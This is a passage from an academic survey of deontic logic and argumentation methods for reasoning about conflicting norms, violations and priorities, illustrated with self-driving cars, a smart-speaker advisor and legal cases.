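| Violation | An obligation and a brute fact | A student must not copy without credit, but has done so |
| Violation | An obligation and an institutional fact | A student with a fee waiver must not be self-funding, but counts as self-funding |
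| Institutional conflict | Two institutional facts | A valid card makes someone a student, but a suspension means that they are not one |
| Dilemma | Two obligations | Applicants must send a certified copy of their passport, but their country's law forbids making one |

A reasoner must not resolve all of these conflicts in the same way. The argument that the student has to retake the exam starts from the fact that the student copied. Another argument concludes that the student ought not to copy. If this argument could defeat the first because their contents are opposed, the student would escape the penalty because copying is forbidden. Pigozzi and van der Torre compare this to wishful thinking, such as inferring that someone will review a paper from the fact that they ought to. They require "realism", which means that adding regulative or permissive norms must never change the brute or institutional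 facts.

DAC meets the realism requirement for ordinary facts, because arguments for facts never use norms and so cannot be attacked. It also meets the first requirement as long as nobody copies the facts into the constraints. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that logicians often exclude violated obligations deliberately, for example to focus on duties the agent can still fulfil. Excluding them is reasonable when an agent is choosing its next action, but the agent needs a second calculation if it also has to report what it did wrong.

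Pigozzi and van der Torre also consider whether breaking a higher-ranked norm brings a lower-ranked one back into force, which they call factual reinstatement. Suppose a guard must keep a gate open, but a higher-ranked norm requires the guard to close the gate and switch off the lights when an alarm sounds. The alarm sounds and the lights are on. Under factual reinstatement, the lights being on contradicts the higher-ranked norm and blocks it, so the guard must keep the gate open. This seems wrong if the guard can still close it. The result depends on writing the two alarm duties as one norm. Makinson and van der Torre found the same sensitivity to wording in the cottage rules. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention earlier work in which van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan accept reinstatement for some kinds of obligation and reject it for others.

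There is no agreed list of tests for representing violations, but Parent and van der Torre include violation detection and compliance detection among the patterns they use to compare systems for deriving obligations.

### Different marks for violations and exceptions

Piazza and Sabatini distinguish violations from exceptions within the proof. In their version of the Jones case, a manager ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. They require every obligation to be consistent with the facts assumed in its derivation.

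The calculus then proves that the manager ought to review the budget, without assuming anything about what she does. It also proves that she ought not to submit it, assuming that she does not review it. Combining the two conclusions would produce a duty to review the budget and not submit it, but this derivation still assumes that she does not review it, so it fails the consistency check. The calculus therefore derives both duties, each under its own assumptions, without deriving the pragmatic oddity.

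Piazza and Sabatini treat exceptions differently. In one of their examples, the duty not to kill a dog, Fido, gives way if Fido is attacking a child. As with the rule about tefillin, they list the attack as a fact that must not hold. A reader can therefore tell from a failed derivation whether the agent broke the norm, in which case the facts contradict what it requires, or an exception applied, in which case one of the listed facts is true.

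Piazza and Sabatini fill in these lists by comparing the obligations in pairs and writing the condition of the more specific one into the less specific one. This is trivial for two norms about a dog, but a thousand norms make almost 500,000 pairs. A program could do much of the work.

### The deontic conflict calculus

Van Berkel and Straßer designed the deontic conflict calculus (DCC) to reason about contrary-to-duty obligations, dilemmas and specificity, the principle that a more specific norm overrides a more general one. They observe that most formal systems do not model how these conflicts interact. DCC represents the conflicts as attacks between arguments, and the resulting graphs yield different kinds of obligation, including ideal and sub-ideal ones.

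An ideal obligation, in the usual sense, is what someone ought to do if nothing has gone wrong, and a sub-ideal obligation is what they ought to do given that something has. For Jones, helping and telling would be ideal obligations, and not telling would be a sub-ideal one. Van Berkel and Straßer capture the two kinds with several inference relations. A reasoner that has both can record that Jones violated an ideal obligation and still advise her on what to do now.

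The cottage rules show why the interaction between kinds of conflict matters. They ban fences but also say that any fence ought to be white, a norm written for owners who break the ban. Near a cliff, a fence is required, so there is no violation to make up for, yet DAC still derives the duty to paint the fence white because there is a fence. That duty should arguably lapse if the white paint is meant to make an illegal fence less ugly, but it should remain if the paint is meant to make fences visible to walkers, and the pair (f, w) is the same for both purposes.

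Resolving a dilemma can also trigger a contrary-to-duty norm. If Smith keeps the weapon to prevent a crime, he may still owe his colleague an explanation. A reasoner that deletes the norm to return the weapon has no record of why he owes one.

Van Berkel and Straßer also relate DCC to preference models of sub-ideality, which order possible situations from better to worse. Such models are common in deontic logic, so this would connect the attacks in an argument graph to an established account of what it means to fall short of the ideal.

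### Chains of reparations

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, instead write the duty and its remedies into a single norm. With their connective ⊗, A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and, if A is violated, B is obligatory and repairs the violation. A chain can continue for as many steps as the rules provide. The order matters because A is preferred to B.

In their system, a sequent such as b ⊢ r stands for a norm and not for an argument about one. The main rule, in its simplest form, combines a norm with another norm that applies when the first is violated:

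From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, ¬A ⊢ B, derive Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B.

Suppose a library has three norms. Borrowers (b) must return their books on time (r). Borrowers who do not must pay a fine (y). Borrowers who do neither must hand in their library card (k).

1. b ⊢ r, a given norm.
2. b, ¬r ⊢ y, a given norm.
3. b ⊢ r ⊗ y, from lines 1 and 2.
4. b, ¬r, ¬y ⊢ k, a given norm.
5. b ⊢ r ⊗ y ⊗ k, from lines 3 and 4.

Line 5 contains everything in the three original norms, so Governatori and Rotolo discard those norms as redundant. They do this only after deriving all the chains they can, because a norm that looks redundant may still be needed to build another chain.

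The finished chain sorts situations into three classes. A situation is ideal if the agent fulfils the primary duty, sub-ideal if the agent violates it but makes up for it, and non-ideal if the agent violates the duty and all its reparations.

| What Ann does | Class |
|---|---|
| Returns the book on time | Ideal |
| Returns it late and pays the fine | Sub-ideal |
| Returns it late, does not pay, and hands in her card | Sub-ideal |
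| Returns it late and does nothing else | Non-ideal |
| Never borrows a book | Ideal |

This result requires combining the norms. On its own, the norm b ⊢ r has no reparation, so a borrower who returned a book late and paid the fine would count as having an unrepaired violation. However, the three classes do not distinguish the second row from the third, although the chain ranks the fine higher. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation in future work.

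Jones's norms are ⊢ h, h ⊢ t and ¬h ⊢ ¬t. The first and third combine into ⊢ h ⊗ ¬t. If she does not go, telling her neighbours would put her in a non-ideal situation and not telling them in a sub-ideal one, so she ought not to tell them. Unlike DAC with its constraint, the system gives this answer without dropping the duty to help, which remains first in the chain.

Governatori and Rotolo describe a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception because someone subject to a norm with a sanction has two acceptable options, to obey or to accept the sanction, and the second is the exceptional one. In their account, the norm stays in force when someone breaks it, whereas the generalisation that birds fly no longer applies to Tweety once we learn that Tweety can't fly.

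This view suits business contracts, where a late supplier may simply pay the agreed penalty, but it suits other norms less well. Forrester's case of the gentle murderer becomes ⊢ ¬k ⊗ g, where k now means that Doe kills and g that he kills gently. A gentle murder is then classed as sub-ideal, as is returning a library book late and paying the fine. The rule also treats keeping quiet as a reparation for Jones's failure to help, although keeping quiet does not repair that failure.

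The rule makes these mistakes because it treats every duty that a violation triggers as compensation for that violation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), which uses a similar operator in a temporal logic, allows for duties that respond to a violation without legally compensating for it. A designer could mark these duties separately, so that an agent that had performed one would still have an outstanding violation.

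Alternatives are also awkward to express. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of John, who eats a cake that his mother was saving for guests. She tells him to buy another cake or apologise. Their language has no "or", so they need two chains, one with buying a cake before apologising and one with the reverse order. The language also has no "and", so it cannot state the constraint that Smith cannot both return the weapon and prevent the crime.

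Later versions of the approach add ⊗ to a standard modal logic with an obligation operator. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial fragment of the resulting logic translates into classical modal logic. In that fragment, chains are a convenient notation for duties and their remedies but add no expressive power.

Reparations also affect which norms count as conflicting. Governatori and Rotolo's system derives a contradiction from a promise to attend a meeting and a promise not to attend it only if neither has a reparation. If another norm requires you to apologise for not attending, the contradiction disappears, because you can stay away and apologise, which keeps one promise and repairs the other.

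This is sensible for meetings, but it means the agent breaks the norm that has a written remedy. If an attorney's client has committed perjury, and the professional code has a penalty for revealing secrets but none for failing to report, the system finds no conflict and concludes that the attorney should reveal the secret and accept the penalty. Legislators tend to attach penalties to the duties they take most seriously, so an agent that reasoned this way could sacrifice the more important duty. Governatori and Rotolo treat conflicts and reparations as separate problems, and leave users to add their own method for resolving the conflicts that remain.

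## Ranking norms by specificity and priority

The deontic argument calculus (DAC) treats the self-driving car's problem much as it treats Smith's. With an emergency vehicle behind the car (e) and a cyclist on its right (c), the facts are F = {e, c}, and the two norms about moving right (m) are N = {(e, m), (c, ¬m)}. Unlike Smith's case, this one needs no constraint, because m and ¬m already contradict each other.

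1. eᶠ, (e, m) ⇒ mᵒ, by Detach.
2. cᶠ, (c, ¬m) ⇒ (¬m)ᵒ, by Detach.
3. mᵒ, (¬m)ᵒ ⇒, by Ax.
4. eᶠ, cᶠ, (e, m), (c, ¬m) ⇒, from lines 1, 2 and 3 by two uses of Cut.
5. eᶠ, cᶠ, (c, ¬m) ⇒ ¬(e, m), from line 4 by R-N.
6. eᶠ, cᶠ, (e, m) ⇒ ¬(c, ¬m), from line 4 by R-N.

Lines 5 and 6 are inapplicability arguments that attack each other. Line 5 also attacks the argument for moving right in line 1, and line 6 attacks the argument for staying put in line 2. This produces two stable extensions, one in which the car must move right and one in which it must not.

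A more cautious reasoner uses the grounded extension. If the calculus includes the rule R-NS, which Arieli and colleagues added, line 4 also yields eᶠ, cᶠ ⇒ ¬{(e, m), (c, ¬m)}. As in Wilma's case, nothing can attack this argument. Apart from facts and tautologies, the car can conclude from the grounded extension only that the two norms cannot apply together.

Floating conclusions don't help the car either. They let Smith conclude that he ought to return the weapon or prevent the crime, but the car's equivalent, "move right or do not move right", is true whatever the car does.

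In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins argue that when two norms directly conflict and neither has priority, a legal reasoner should treat both courses of action as permitted. Other norms may depend on what is permitted, and a judge cannot refuse to decide whether those norms apply. This approach may work in court, but it would permit the car to drive into the cyclist's path.

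Engesser and Ciabattoni want the car to stay where it is. DAC has no rule that favours this answer, and van Berkel and Strasser leave priorities to future work.

### Specificity

The oldest way to choose between norms is to prefer the more specific one, which lawyers call *lex specialis*. In Horty's example, you should not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you should eat it with your fingers. If a means "there is asparagus" and g means "you eat with your fingers", the norms are (⊤, ¬g) and (a, g). The asparagus norm has the narrower condition, so it takes priority.

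Specificity also gives the right result for the cottage near a cliff, because the norm requiring a fence there has a narrower condition than the general ban on fences.

Agata Ciabattoni and Björn Lellmann build this principle into a proof system in *Sequent Rules for Reasoning and Conflict Resolution in Conditional Norms* (2021). They also allow an explicit superiority relation, which is a list of which norms outrank which. In outline, a norm (a, b) supports an obligation to do x in a situation s under three conditions:

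- s entails a, so the norm applies.
- b entails x.
- (a, b) prevails over any conflicting norm that also applies in s, because it is more specific or because the superiority relation ranks it higher.

At a meal with asparagus, the rules support eating with your fingers. For the car, s is e ∧ c, meaning that an emergency vehicle is approaching and a cyclist is present. Specificity cannot rank the two norms here because either condition can hold without the other, so neither is narrower. Somebody has to add to the superiority relation that (c, ¬m) outranks (e, m).

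A designer could get the same result by adding a third norm, (e ∧ c, ¬m), which is more specific than (e, m). But that norm would still express the designer's own judgment that the cyclist matters more.

Ranking norms by specificity can also make a violation look like an exception. In Makinson and van der Torre's version of the cottage rules, one norm bans fences and dogs, and another requires a fence if there is a dog. The second norm conflicts with the first and has a narrower condition. If it overrides the ban, an owner with a dog has violated nothing, although the rules forbid dogs.

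One remedy is to check whether the narrower condition itself breaches the general norm. Having a dog breaches the ban, so the norm about dogs is a contrary-to-duty norm, whereas the norm about cliffs is an exception because being near a cliff breaches nothing. The conflict calculus of van Berkel and Straßer also treats these as different types of conflict.

### Three procedures for one ranking

Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) use a well-known puzzle to show that ranking all the norms from highest to lowest can still leave something to be decided (*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*).

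Corporal O'Reilly takes orders from three officers. The Captain orders that the heating be on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, orders that the window be closed in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on. It is winter (w). If h means "the heating is on" and o means "the window is open", the norms from lowest to highest priority are (w, h), (w, ¬o) and (h, o).

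O'Reilly can follow any two of the three orders, but not all three. Without the ranking, DAC would produce three stable extensions, each leaving out one officer's order. Liao and colleagues describe three procedures for applying the ranking, and each selects a different extension.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, unless the result would contradict something already accepted. The heating is off at first, so the condition of the Colonel's order does not hold. *Greedy* therefore applies the Major's order to close the window, then the Captain's order to turn on the heating. The condition of the Colonel's order now holds, but *Greedy* does not apply the order, because it would contradict the Major's.

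*Reduction* starts by guessing the final set of obligations. It takes every norm whose condition holds in the facts or in the guess, removes the condition, and runs Greedy on the result. The guess is correct if Greedy returns the same set. Suppose the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open. All three norms apply from the start, so Greedy applies the Colonel's order first, which opens the window and blocks the Major's order. The Captain's order then turns on the heating, so the result matches the guess. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is closed, Greedy still opens the window, so the guess fails.

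*Optimization* goes through the norms from highest to lowest priority, whether or not they apply yet, and keeps each one that is jointly consistent with the facts and the norms already kept. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders but leaves out the Captain's, because turning on the heating would bring the other two into conflict.

| Procedure | O'Reilly's duties | Order left out |
|---|---|---|
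| Greedy | Heating on, window closed | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Window closed | The Captain's |

Liao and colleagues do not claim that any of these is the right logic, but Greedy is hard to defend here because it leaves out the highest-ranking officer's order. Optimization seems the most suitable for an agent that can plan ahead, since it avoids minor duties that would force the agent to neglect more important ones.

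The procedures give different results only because O'Reilly can still decide whether to turn on the heating. If it is already on, the Colonel's order applies from the start, and O'Reilly must open the window under all three procedures. The procedures also give the same result for the car, because neither of its norms triggers the other. If the norm about cyclists ranks higher, the car must stay where it is.

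A ranking can also correct DAC's odd result about Ann's meeting, where the ban on notes counted against holding the meeting. If the norm requiring notes at meetings ranks lowest, all three procedures have Ann hold the meeting without taking notes.

### Comparing the strength of arguments

Liao and colleagues also connect these procedures to argument graphs. An argument may use several norms, so one has to work out its strength from their ranks. O'Reilly has two arguments about the window:

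- The window ought to be open, by the Captain's order (rank 1) and then the Colonel's (rank 3).
- The window ought to be closed, by the Major's order (rank 2).

Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its lowest-ranked norm, so the argument for opening the window has strength 1 and loses. The same argument has strength 3 and wins under the last-link principle, where an argument's strength is that of the last norm it uses.

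Liao and colleagues prove that, for rankings without ties, Greedy gives the same obligations as the stable extension under the weakest-link principle, and Reduction gives the same obligations as the one under the last-link principle. Their version of weakest link ignores norms that the two arguments being compared share.

Optimization requires more defeats than the weakest-link principle provides. Under that principle alone, O'Reilly's argument for turning on the heating survives because no argument concludes that the heating should be off. Liao and colleagues therefore add a rule: when an argument loses, they also reject the part of it that ends with its weakest norm, and everything built on that part. The argument for opening the window loses, and its weakest norm is the Captain's order, so the argument for turning on the heating is rejected too.

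Greedy and Optimization always give exactly one result for a ranking without ties, but Reduction may give several or none. Suppose a host has these norms, from lowest to highest:

1. Invite Ben.
2. Do not invite Ben.
3. If you invite Ben, invite Carla.
4. If you invite Carla, invite Ben.

The guess that the host invites both succeeds because norm 4 applies and outranks norm 2. The guess that the host does not invite Ben also succeeds, because norms 3 and 4 do not apply and norm 2 outranks norm 1. The host still has to choose, even though the ranking is complete.

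Later work still uses more than one principle. The system in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) lets the user compare arguments by all their norms or only by their last ones. In both cases, an argument that uses no norms is stronger than one that uses any.

The results of Liao and colleagues also apply to a simple language that has negation but no "and" or "or", so one can't use it to state that Smith ought to return the weapon or prevent the crime. DAC has a richer language but no ranking of norms, so combining the two approaches would be useful.

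### Letting the latest instruction win

Some agents, such as household robots, take instructions from people who add exceptions and change their minds, rather than receiving a ranked code of norms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents a system for such agents that records what a person said and when, and infers from this what that person now considers obligatory, optional or forbidden.

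The system detects conflicts using a principle called deontic inheritance. Obligations pass from specific actions to more general ones, so if you must help cook, you must cook, because helping to cook is a way of cooking. Prohibitions pass from general actions to more specific ones, so if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. Two instructions conflict if they assign incompatible statuses to the same action in circumstances that both cover. The system resolves the conflict with default rules, whose conclusions hold unless a later instruction contradicts them.

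| Earlier instruction | Later instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You must help cook | You cannot help cook | You must not help cook |
| You cannot cook vegetables | You must help cook vegetables | You must help cook vegetables, but must not otherwise cook them |
| You must help cook vegetables | You cannot cook vegetables | You must not cook vegetables, even as a helper |
| You must cook | You cannot cook vegetables | You must cook something else |

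Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about pairs of instructions like these. In seven, the instructions conflict and the later one takes priority, though sometimes only by adding an exception to the earlier one. In the other five, the order makes no difference because there is no conflict. The last row of the table is an example, since you can cook without cooking vegetables.

They conclude that preferring the more specific norm is a "red herring". Designers of multi-agent systems often use this preference to resolve cases like the one in the last row, but inheritance alone gives the right answer.

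This conclusion depends on accepting inheritance, the principle also behind Ross's paradox about posting or burning a letter. Governatori and Mullins reject it as a strict rule in law. Suppose one norm forbids camping on public streets at any time and another permits it on Tuesdays. With strict inheritance, the general ban would include a ban on Tuesdays and contradict the permission. Governatori and Mullins suggest making inheritance defeasible, so that the more specific permission can block the Tuesday ban.

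The theorems also establish less about specificity than the conclusion suggests. The five cases without a conflict depend on how specific the *actions* are, but the asparagus norm is more specific in its *condition*. Both table manners concern the same action, eating with your fingers, so Olson and colleagues' system treats them as a real conflict and gives priority to the later one. A child who learned the asparagus rule before the general rule would therefore have to eat asparagus with a fork.

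Preferring the latest instruction makes sense when one person changes their own wishes, but much less sense for a traffic code. The car's two norms conflict directly, so the car would move into the cyclist's path if legislators had revised the norm about emergency vehicles more recently.

### Dropping norms or setting them aside

Another approach resolves conflicts before the agent is deployed, so that it doesn't have to reason about them while acting. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, draws a graph in which each point is a norm and each line joins two norms that conflict. An algorithm then colours the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour, which means that norms of the same colour are compatible.

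The simplest method, ColourResolve, gives each colour a score, keeps the norms of the colour with the highest score and permanently drops the rest. A second version also keeps any norm compatible with those. Joyce proves that the first method always produces an admissible set and the second a complete extension. The first proof is easy because Joyce treats every conflict as an attack in both directions, so any set of compatible norms defends itself.

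Dropping a norm permanently is often unnecessary. Suppose a shop assistant has to answer the phone immediately and also has to serve customers at the till from ten to eleven. The two duties conflict only when the phone rings during that hour. Joyce's ColourCurtail method keeps both norms but sets the weaker one aside whenever the stronger one applies and the assistant can obey the stronger one. If serving customers ranks higher, the assistant still has to answer the phone immediately during the rest of the day.

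Joyce tested the norm-dropping methods on random sets of 16 norms with varying numbers of conflicts. The methods kept more norms than random removal of conflicting norms. When the score favoured the largest colour, they kept about as many as an earlier method that looks for the largest set of compatible norms. Joyce did not test ColourCurtail. The number of norms kept is also a poor measure of success if some norms matter much more than others.

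The score for ranked norms has a more serious problem. It counts how often a norm of the given colour outranks a norm it conflicts with. Suppose a car has four norms, from highest to lowest:

1. Do not endanger cyclists.
2. Make way for emergency vehicles.
3. Do not cross a solid line.
4. Do not enter the bus lane.

The car can only make way by moving right, which would break the other three norms. Those three are compatible, so they share a colour, and making way has a colour of its own. Making way outranks two of the norms it conflicts with, so its colour scores 2. The other colour scores 1, because only the norm about cyclists outranks making way. ColourResolve therefore keeps only the norm to make way, and the car endangers the cyclist. ColourCurtail has the same problem, because it would set aside the norm about cyclists in this situation.

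Joyce's algorithms work with any score, so a designer could use one that compares the highest-ranked norms first. A designer should also check the formulas Joyce gives for recency and specificity, because as written they favour the earlier norm and the one with fewer conditions, the opposite of what Joyce intends.

None of these methods records what the agent owes for the norm it did not follow. Governatori and Mullins describe a court case in which a company planned to carry out two contracts with two ships, *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*. When *Super Servant 2* sank, the company could no longer fulfil both contracts. It gave up one, and the court ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations remained in force and that the company owed compensation for whichever one it failed to meet. An agent that drops the lower-ranked norm would choose the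 right contract to fulfil but would have no reason to pay damages for the other.

### Who makes the ethical choice

These methods seem to avoid the ethical question by leaving it to whoever writes the ranking. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* makes a related complaint that work combining deontic logic with logics of knowledge and action does not directly address how to choose between options on ethical grounds. Sanjay Modgil and Michael Luck, whom Joyce quotes, argue that receiving preferences from outside is not enough, because a flexible agent must also be able to reason about them.

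Joyce derives the ranking from properties of the norms, such as when they were issued and how much authority the issuer had. This makes the ranking less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose which property counts. The properties can conflict, for example when an older norm is more specific but a newer one comes from a higher authority. None of them explains why a cyclist's safety matters more than an ambulance's delay.

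The objection is therefore correct about where the choice is made, but that may not be a defect. The car has to act, and without a ranking it would have to choose arbitrarily between its two stable extensions. A written ranking at least lets regulators and the public see what the car will sacrifice and object before anyone gets hurt. Designers can also base the ranking on the views of the people affected or on the values behind the norms, or replace it with numerical weights.

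A better reason for concern is that publishing the ranking reveals only part of the choice. Even if O'Reilly's officers agreed about who outranks whom, whether he opened or closed the window would still depend on which procedure a programmer had selected. For a car, that selection could decide whose safety comes first, though everyone involved may see it as a technical detail. Reviewers need to see the ranking, the procedure, and the results for cases in which one duty triggers another.

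## Letting stakeholders and values decide

A single author usually ranks the norms, but an autonomous system often answers to several parties. A smart speaker, for example, has a manufacturer, operates under a country's laws and listens to the people in a household. If it overhears plans for an attack, these parties may disagree about what it should do. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that takes norms from every party and recommends a course of action.

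### Arguments from several sources

Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance because nobody can consult the stakeholders each time the speaker has to act. Some norms impose obligations, some define what something counts as (constitutive norms), and some create exceptions to obligations (permissions).

The advisor builds arguments by applying these norms to the facts. It can apply several constitutive norms in a row, but it never derives one obligation from another, because Liao and colleagues want to avoid the problems that deontic detachment causes in cases like Jones's. Two arguments conflict when their conclusions are opposed. Facts, constitutive norms and permissions take priority over obligations, but obligations from different stakeholders start with equal priority.

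In their main example, the speaker's recordings reveal a serious threat to society. The stakeholders' norms produce five arguments:

| Argument | Source of the norm | Fact | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal system | The company made the speaker | It must comply with the law |
| Privacy | Household | The speaker collects user data | It must protect users' privacy |
| Report | Household | The data reveal a threat | It must report the threat |
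| Collect | Manufacturer | The data reveal a threat | It must collect data without users' permission |
| Business | Manufacturer | The company is registered in Norway | The company does business in Norway |

The legal system also has a norm that companies doing business in Norway must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It can't use this norm alone because it has no norm about what counts as doing business there.

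All the stakeholders share a list of which conclusions attack which. Privacy and Law attack each other, as do Privacy and Collect. Privacy also attacks Report, and Collect attacks Law, but these two attacks are one-way.

### Three attempts at agreement

The advisor first considers each stakeholder separately. The legal system accepts Law and the manufacturer accepts Collect. The household accepts Privacy, which defeats the household's own argument for reporting the threat. These three demands are incompatible, so the speaker faces a dilemma.

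The first attempt to resolve it puts all five arguments into one graph and adds the attacks between stakeholders. The advisor then looks for preferred extensions, which are complete extensions that can't be made any larger. (The grounded extension would often contain no recommendation at all.) There are two:

- Collect, Report and Business
- Privacy and Business

Law is in neither, because Collect attacks it and the only argument that attacks Collect is Privacy, which also attacks Law. The speaker must either collect data and report the threat, or protect its users' privacy.

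The second attempt merges the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from different stakeholders. By the manufacturer's norm, the company does business in Norway, and by the legal system's norm, it must therefore comply with the GDPR. This new argument and Collect attack each other, which also gives Law a defender. There are now three preferred extensions, each of which also contains Business:

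- Law, Report and GDPR
- Collect and Report
- Privacy and GDPR

Pooling the stakeholders' knowledge made the disagreement worse here, but Liao and colleagues also give a variant in which it helps. The variant replaces the legal system's GDPR norm with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. The resulting argument is a permission, so it outranks the obligations, and in their analysis it defeats both Privacy and Collect. Only Law and Report remain, so there is no dilemma.

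The defeat of Collect is puzzling, since permission to disregard privacy hardly seems like a reason against collecting data without consent. If Collect were not defeated, it would defeat Law, and the speaker would have to collect data and report the threat.

The third attempt uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence. The advisor has three:

- If the device collects data, the legal system outranks the manufacturer.
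- If it finds a threat, the legal system outranks the household.
- If it finds no threat, the household outranks the legal system.

The first two apply in the main example, and they change three of the conflicts:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Law and Privacy attack each other | Only Law attacks Privacy |
| Collect attacks Law | Law attacks Collect |
| GDPR and Collect attack each other | Only GDPR attacks Collect |

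The GDPR argument relies on norms from both the legal system and the manufacturer. When the advisor compares two arguments, it ignores any stakeholder they have in common, so this argument still beats Collect, which relies only on the manufacturer.

The advisor then checks which of the three extensions from the second attempt are still extensions under the revised attacks. Only the extension containing Law, Report and GDPR passes, so the speaker must comply with the law and the GDPR, and must report the threat. The duty to report came from the household, which had set it aside in favour of privacy.

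If the recordings revealed no threat, Report and Collect would disappear, the household would outrank the legal system, and the speaker would have to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

In the main example, the speaker must obey a data protection law but need not protect privacy. This odd result occurs because the shared list marks complying with the law and protecting privacy as opposites. Stakeholders cannot dispute that list in any of the three attempts, so a mistake in it can affect every later step.

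Precedence rules may also leave more than one extension. Liao and colleagues suggest the advisor could then let the agent choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that don't conflict with one another. A self-driving car may not have time for all three attempts, so it could improve its answer step by step until it has to act.

The advisor can also use the graph to explain decisions. If a user asks why the speaker did not protect their privacy, the advisor can answer that the duty to comply with the law defeated the duty to protect privacy, because the law outranks the household when there is a threat. But the advisor can't justify the precedence rule to a user who thinks the rule is wrong.

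### Appealing to values

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, by Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, bases such choices on the values that norms serve, such as safety. The agent first maps out the situation, including where each combination of everyone's actions would lead and which values it would promote or demote. It then works out what it believes about the current state and what others are likely to do. Finally, it builds and evaluates arguments for and against its options.

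Each argument appeals to a value, and an attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacker's. Bench-Capon and Modgil call a ranking of values an "audience", because people who rank values differently can accept different arguments. For a given audience, the graph has exactly one preferred extension if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that appeal to the same value.

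Their main example of a justified violation is set in Britain, where drivers must keep to the left. A stationary obstacle blocks a driver's lane. The driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, and so can any oncoming driver, which gives 25 combinations. The table shows the most important ones.

| Action | If an oncoming car continues | If no car is coming |
|---|---|---|
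| Continue or slow down | Hits the obstacle | Hits the obstacle |
| Stop | Safe, but no progress | Safe, but no progress |
| Change lane | Head-on collision | Safe, with progress |
| Mount the pavement | May hit pedestrians | May hit pedestrians |

The argument for changing lanes appeals to progress. If a car is coming, an objection to this argument appeals to safety. For a driver who ranks safety above progress, the objection succeeds, so the driver should stop and obey the norm. A driver who ranks progress higher can dismiss the objection and pull out, hoping the other car will stop.

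If no car is coming, there is no safety objection to changing lane. Stopping would sacrifice progress without making anyone safer, and mounting the pavement would still put pedestrians at risk. Even a driver who puts safety first should therefore break the norm by changing lane. The method identifies both the reason to break the norm and the best way to do it.

A legislator could write an exception for blocked lanes, and Bench-Capon and Modgil expect people to turn decisions like this into exceptions over time. But nobody can foresee every case. Bollards may keep a park safe by keeping vehicles out, but they also block an ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack. Similarly, an agent whose designers have removed every forbidden action can't break a norm when an unforeseen case calls for it.

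The method evaluates actions, not obligations, so it doesn't track what an agent is obliged to do after breaking a norm. A designer would need a deontic logic for that, and Bench-Capon and Modgil expect a complete model to include one.

Values can also justify adopting a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and has no food in winter. Ranking life above pleasure supports a norm against playing. Simulations suggest that such norms collapse unless people punish those who break them, so a second norm forbids giving the grasshopper food. But this lets the grasshopper die so that the ant can feast. To justify the second norm, Bench-Capon and Modgil add justice as a value ranked above the grasshopper's life.

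In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father faces the same choice and feeds his son, which fits a ranking of mercy above justice. The answer therefore depends heavily on which values someone includes. Adding a value to justify a particular norm comes close to what Horty called "wishful formalization".

### Justifying a violation to others

An agent that breaks a norm for a good reason may still have to convince other people. In 2023, Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, proposed three tests for its justification, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision. Others can challenge its explanation in three ways:

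- *Objective validity.* Is there evidence that a collision was about to happen?
- *Subjective validity.* Did the car believe that one was about to happen?
- *Practical validity.* Was it sensible to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

Singh and Singh apply these tests to five reasons for breaking a norm: to protect one's own interests, to protect a client's interests, to act on one's values, to serve the public interest, and to protest against a norm. They look for examples in court cases instead of inventing scenarios or running surveys, because the parties have real stakes and argue both sides at length.

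In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the family's use of the dock. Singh and Singh count this justification as objectively valid because nobody doubted that there was a storm.

Two cases about confidentiality resemble the smart speaker's dilemma. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected a therapist's notes even though another court wanted to see them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a psychiatrist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychiatrist alerted campus police but did not warn the woman or her parents. The patient later killed her, and the California Supreme Court allowed her parents to sue. Together, the cases support a duty of confidentiality except when someone is in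 imminent danger. The advisor's precedence rules similarly depend on whether there is a threat.

Other examples fit less well. Singh and Singh illustrate the public interest with the ban on smoking on aircraft, but the ban is a new norm that restricts people's freedom, not a case of someone breaking a norm.

They turn each of the five reasons into a pattern of argument. For instance, an agent should protect its client's interests, and breaking a certain norm would protect them, so the agent should break it. The conclusion is defeasible, and others can challenge it by asking whether the violation passes each of the three tests.

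The same act can pass or fail these tests depending on the reason for it. Suppose a volunteer overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. If the volunteer only wants to help the client buy an expensive house, Singh and Singh think the lie may be subjectively valid but not objectively valid, because the repayments could harm the client. If the volunteer is making up for the bank's bias against minorities, they suggest the lie may pass all three tests. But the second lie could also harm the client, because the volunteer's motive doesn't affect whether the client can afford the repayments.

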